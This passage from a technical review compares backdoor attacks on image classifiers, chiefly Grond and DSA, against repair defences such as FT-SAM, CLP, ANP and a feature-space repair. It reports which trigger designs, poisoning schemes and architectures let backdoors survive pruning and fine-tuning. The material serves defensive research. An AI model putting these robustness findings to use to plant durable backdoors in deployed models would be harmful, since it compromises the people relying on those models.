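With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Grond had an average ASR of 91.7% after the four pruning methods and 93.4% after the five fine-tuning methods. After FT-SAM, Grond's ASR was 80.1%, compared with 1.0% for WaNet. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both of Grond's averages were still about 85% or higher. Grond's ASR averaged over FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP was 86.4% on traffic signs and 92.2% on ImageNet200.

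Even when Xu and Koffas used the real trigger to find and prune the channels with the highest TAC, clean accuracy fell along with the attack success rate. This result differs from those for the ten older attacks, and it fits the low TAC, UCLC and TUP in the table.

These comparisons change the trigger and the training together. A separate test kept Grond's trigger and omitted only the step that weakens suspicious channels. On an InceptionNeXt network, FT-SAM then reduced the ASR to 2.4%, but left it at 92.0% when the attack included the step. The image change was equally faint in both cases, so its faintness can't explain why only one backdoor survived. CLP or FT-SAM could also remove the backdoor on ResNet18 without this step.

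The choice of trigger still matters. Xu and Koffas tried three kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10, keeping the training settings and the maximum change to any pixel the same.

| Perturbation | ASR before repair | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Optimised separately for each image | 69.3% | 46.6% | 24.6% |
| One optimised pattern for all images | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

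Random noise never worked as a trigger. The version that varied between images was weaker from the start, and repair removed a larger share of its success, so varying the trigger may make an attack weaker and easier to repair. In this setting, a visible patch was easier to remove than the faint pattern. Xu and Koffas pasted a small picture of a car onto the images, and FT-SAM reduced the attack's success rate to between 7% and 31%, depending on the target class and the labelling.

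An older attack, AdvDoor, shows that a faint trigger can sometimes survive even when the attacker only poisons data. In these tests, it used the same trigger as Grond but without Grond's special training step. FT-SAM reduced AdvDoor's ASR to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 98.9% on ImageNet200.

### Where Grond fails

Grond's resistance depends on how the attacker poisons the training data, which a description of the trigger would leave out. In its standard form, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. WaNet and most of the other attacks add the trigger to images from other classes and change their labels. When Xu and Koffas used Grond's trigger this second way, at a 5% poisoning rate, FT-SAM reduced the ASR from 100% to zero.

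They conjecture that the changed labels interfere with what the model learns about the true classes. If so, WaNet's weakness might come partly from its labels. But the result depends strongly on the poisoning rate. At 0.5%, the relabelled version of Grond kept an ASR of 99.0% after FT-SAM, so changing labels doesn't always make a backdoor fragile.

The architecture matters too. FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR to between 17% and 24% on DenseNet121. On a small InceptionNeXt network, it left an ASR of 2.2% when the attacker had prepared the trigger on a ResNet18, but 90.1% when the attacker had used the victim's architecture. On four vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM and FST all left the ASR above 97%. Xu and Koffas adapted the training step and allowed a stronger trigger for these models, so the results don't show that transformers themselves make the backdoor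 more robust.

An attempt to get the same robustness from training data alone also failed. Xu and Koffas added some poisoned images to classes other than the target, hoping to limit how much the weights changed. The most successful version had an ASR of 90.8% before repair and 5.8% after CLP. At least in this experiment, the attacker needed to control the training process.

### Adding Grond's training step to other attacks

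If WaNet is fragile because its backdoor is concentrated in certain channels, spreading the backdoor across more channels should protect it. Xu and Koffas added Grond's training step to the other attacks in their study and repaired the models with ANP. The step raised the ASR after repair for every attack, especially BadNets, Blended, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, but only slightly for WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack.

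Xu and Koffas see this as a sign that the last three attacks need prominent features because they change the image so little. That is possible, but Grond and AdvDoor benefited even though their triggers are also faint. The kind of change may explain the difference better. Grond and AdvDoor use a pattern that already resembles evidence for the target class, whereas a warp or a reduced palette has no natural connection to that class. The network may need a separate way of recognising such a trigger, which would be harder to spread over the features it already has. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the one based on the size of the change.

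It also does not show how well the modified attacks would survive other repairs. A backdoor that is harder for ANP to prune may still be easy to remove with FT-SAM, which changes weights throughout the network.

### DSA and regions without clean images

Grond uses one pattern for all images. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) propose a different way to survive repair, in which a network generates a separate trigger for each image. The trigger changes no colour value by more than four levels on the 0–255 scale. Its PSNR is therefore at least 36, which makes it fainter than WaNet's by that measure. The attacker only poisons data and doesn't control the victim's training.

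The argument starts from what an ideal classifier would learn from a mixture of clean and triggered images. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of clean images around a point x, and q(x) the density of triggered ones. If μ(x) is the probability that a clean image at x belongs to the target class, the classifier should assign that class the probability

[(1 − ρ) p(x) μ(x) + ρ q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)]

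Suppose the poisoning rate is 1% and no clean image near x belongs to the target class, so μ(x) = 0. If the density of triggered images near x is ten times that of clean images, before weighting by the poisoning rate, the target class gets a probability of 0.1 / 1.09, or about 9%. If it is a thousand times as high, the probability is 10 / 10.99, or about 91%. The backdoor therefore works best, and interferes least with clean images, where clean images are rare. DSA trains its trigger generator to move images into such regions.

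The same placement should make repair harder, because fine-tuning corrects the model using clean images, and hardly any of them lie in the regions that matter to the backdoor. An invisible trigger can still end up in a region full of clean images, so Wang and colleagues argue that its position matters more than the size of the change.

This second step is less certain than the first. The formula describes densities of images, while the argument about repair concerns features inside the network. A network also uses the same weights for all images, so training on clean ones can change its outputs on other images. Experiments are needed to show whether the backdoor survives.

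Wang and colleagues tested three forms of fine-tuning, of which FST was the strongest, using clean data equal to 2% of the training set. Each cell below gives DSA's ASR after FST, then in parentheses the highest ASR among six other attacks. Those six included ISSBA and BppAttack but not WaNet or Input-Aware.

| Dataset | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% (1.5%) | 96.7% (0.2%) | 100% (0.2%) |
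| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% (13.8%) | 79.4% (8.6%) | 60.2% (5.2%) |
| GTSRB | 52.3% (0.6%) | 40.2% (0.4%) | 71.3% (0.2%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% (6.8%) | 43.3% (3.1%) | 31.5% (1.3%) |

The paper describes DSA's advantage over the strongest competitor as 50 to 85 percentage points, but in its results the advantage ranges from about 30 points on Tiny ImageNet to over 98 on MNIST. The gap is large everywhere under FST, but not under the other two methods. On traffic signs with 5% of the data poisoned, ISSBA kept an ASR of 90.1% and 88.4% after those two methods, compared with 74.8% and 69.1%, respectively, for DSA.

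It is also unclear which layers those two methods trained. The main text describes the first as fine-tuning the layers that extract features, and the second as resetting the final layer and then training the whole network. The appendix describes both as training only the final layer. If the appendix is right, these were much weaker repairs, and surviving them is less impressive.

DSA also resisted pruning on CIFAR-10. With Fine-Pruning, its ASR stayed near 100% until almost all 512 filters in the pruned layer were gone, by which point clean accuracy had collapsed. RNP disabled all the other attacks, but against DSA it removed almost no neurons and left the ASR at 100%.

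The tests did not include FT-SAM, I-BAU, ANP or CLP, which are important omissions because these methods don't rely only on the original clean images. I-BAU changes the images to provoke errors, FT-SAM and ANP perturb the weights, and CLP uses no images at all. Any of them might affect regions that clean images don't reach. Wang and colleagues cite I-BAU and FT-SAM as methods that defeat earlier attacks, so these two would have been natural tests.

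DSA's robustness also depends on the clean classifier that the attacker uses to design the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the ASR before repair was above 99% whether this classifier was moderately large or very small. After FST, the ASR was 87.1% with the larger classifier but only 43.9% with the smaller one. Being faint and sample-specific was evidently not enough to make the second trigger as resistant to repair as the first.

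SampDetox, a defence that treats suspicious images instead of repairing the model, reduced DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%. That was the highest ASR among the attacks tested, but far below what DSA kept after fine-tuning.

### Repair by reconstructing trigger-activated changes

If an attacker can spread a backdoor over many channels, defenders may do better to look for its combined effect. The repair by Iwahana and colleagues does this by finding the smallest change to the final features that would make the model assign every clean image to a given class. It doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger in the image or decide which channels are suspicious.

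Let hᵢ be the features of clean image i, and let w_j be the final layer's weights for class j. For class k, the change is the shortest vector s that satisfies

(w_k − w_j) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0

for every image i and every other class j, leaving aside the final layer's constant terms. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as a search for a trigger in the image can.

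A backdoor should bring the target class unusually close to the other classes, so the target class's vector should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues flag a class if its vector is more than two standard deviations shorter than average. The target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than average for BadNets, 2.60 for Blended, 2.91 for WaNet and 2.92 for Input-Aware. In a clean model, the shortest vector was 1.48 standard deviations below average.

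The defender then fine-tunes the model on two losses at once:

L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β L(g(hᵢ + s), yᵢ)

where g is the final layer and yᵢ is the image's true label. The first loss preserves clean accuracy, and the second trains the model to ignore s.

On traffic signs, as on CIFAR-10, the repair worked less well against BadNets than against the hidden triggers. It left an ASR of 6.8% for BadNets, 7.1% for Blended and zero for both WaNet and Input-Aware. With the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 4.7% for BadNets, 3.1% for Blended and 0.7% for both WaNet and Input-Aware. FT-SAM had done far worse against BadNets in both tests, so the new repair was much more consistent against patches.

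Iwahana and colleagues justify the method partly by assuming that a trigger that changes the image only slightly must also change the features only slightly. This conflicts with Xu and Koffas's explanation, and the TAC measurements for WaNet and BppAttack suggest that it is wrong. The repair can still work, because s only has to point in roughly the same direction as the real change in the features. In Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, s and the real change were strongly correlated across neurons.

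The main tests cover six attacks, including WaNet and Input-Aware, but not Grond or DSA. Spreading the backdoor over many channels would not by itself defeat this method, since s can involve all of them. Grond might still evade it if its target class didn't lie unusually close to the others. DSA's triggers vary, so a single vector may not describe their effects well unless they all move the features in a similar direction.

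Xu and Koffas did test Grond against another broad defence, adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on images altered to cause errors. This seemed promising because Grond's trigger is also designed to mislead a network. On ResNet18, adversarial training lowered the ASR only from 98.0% to 89.7%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 88.6%. On DenseNet121, the ASR fell from 81.1% to 64.3%.
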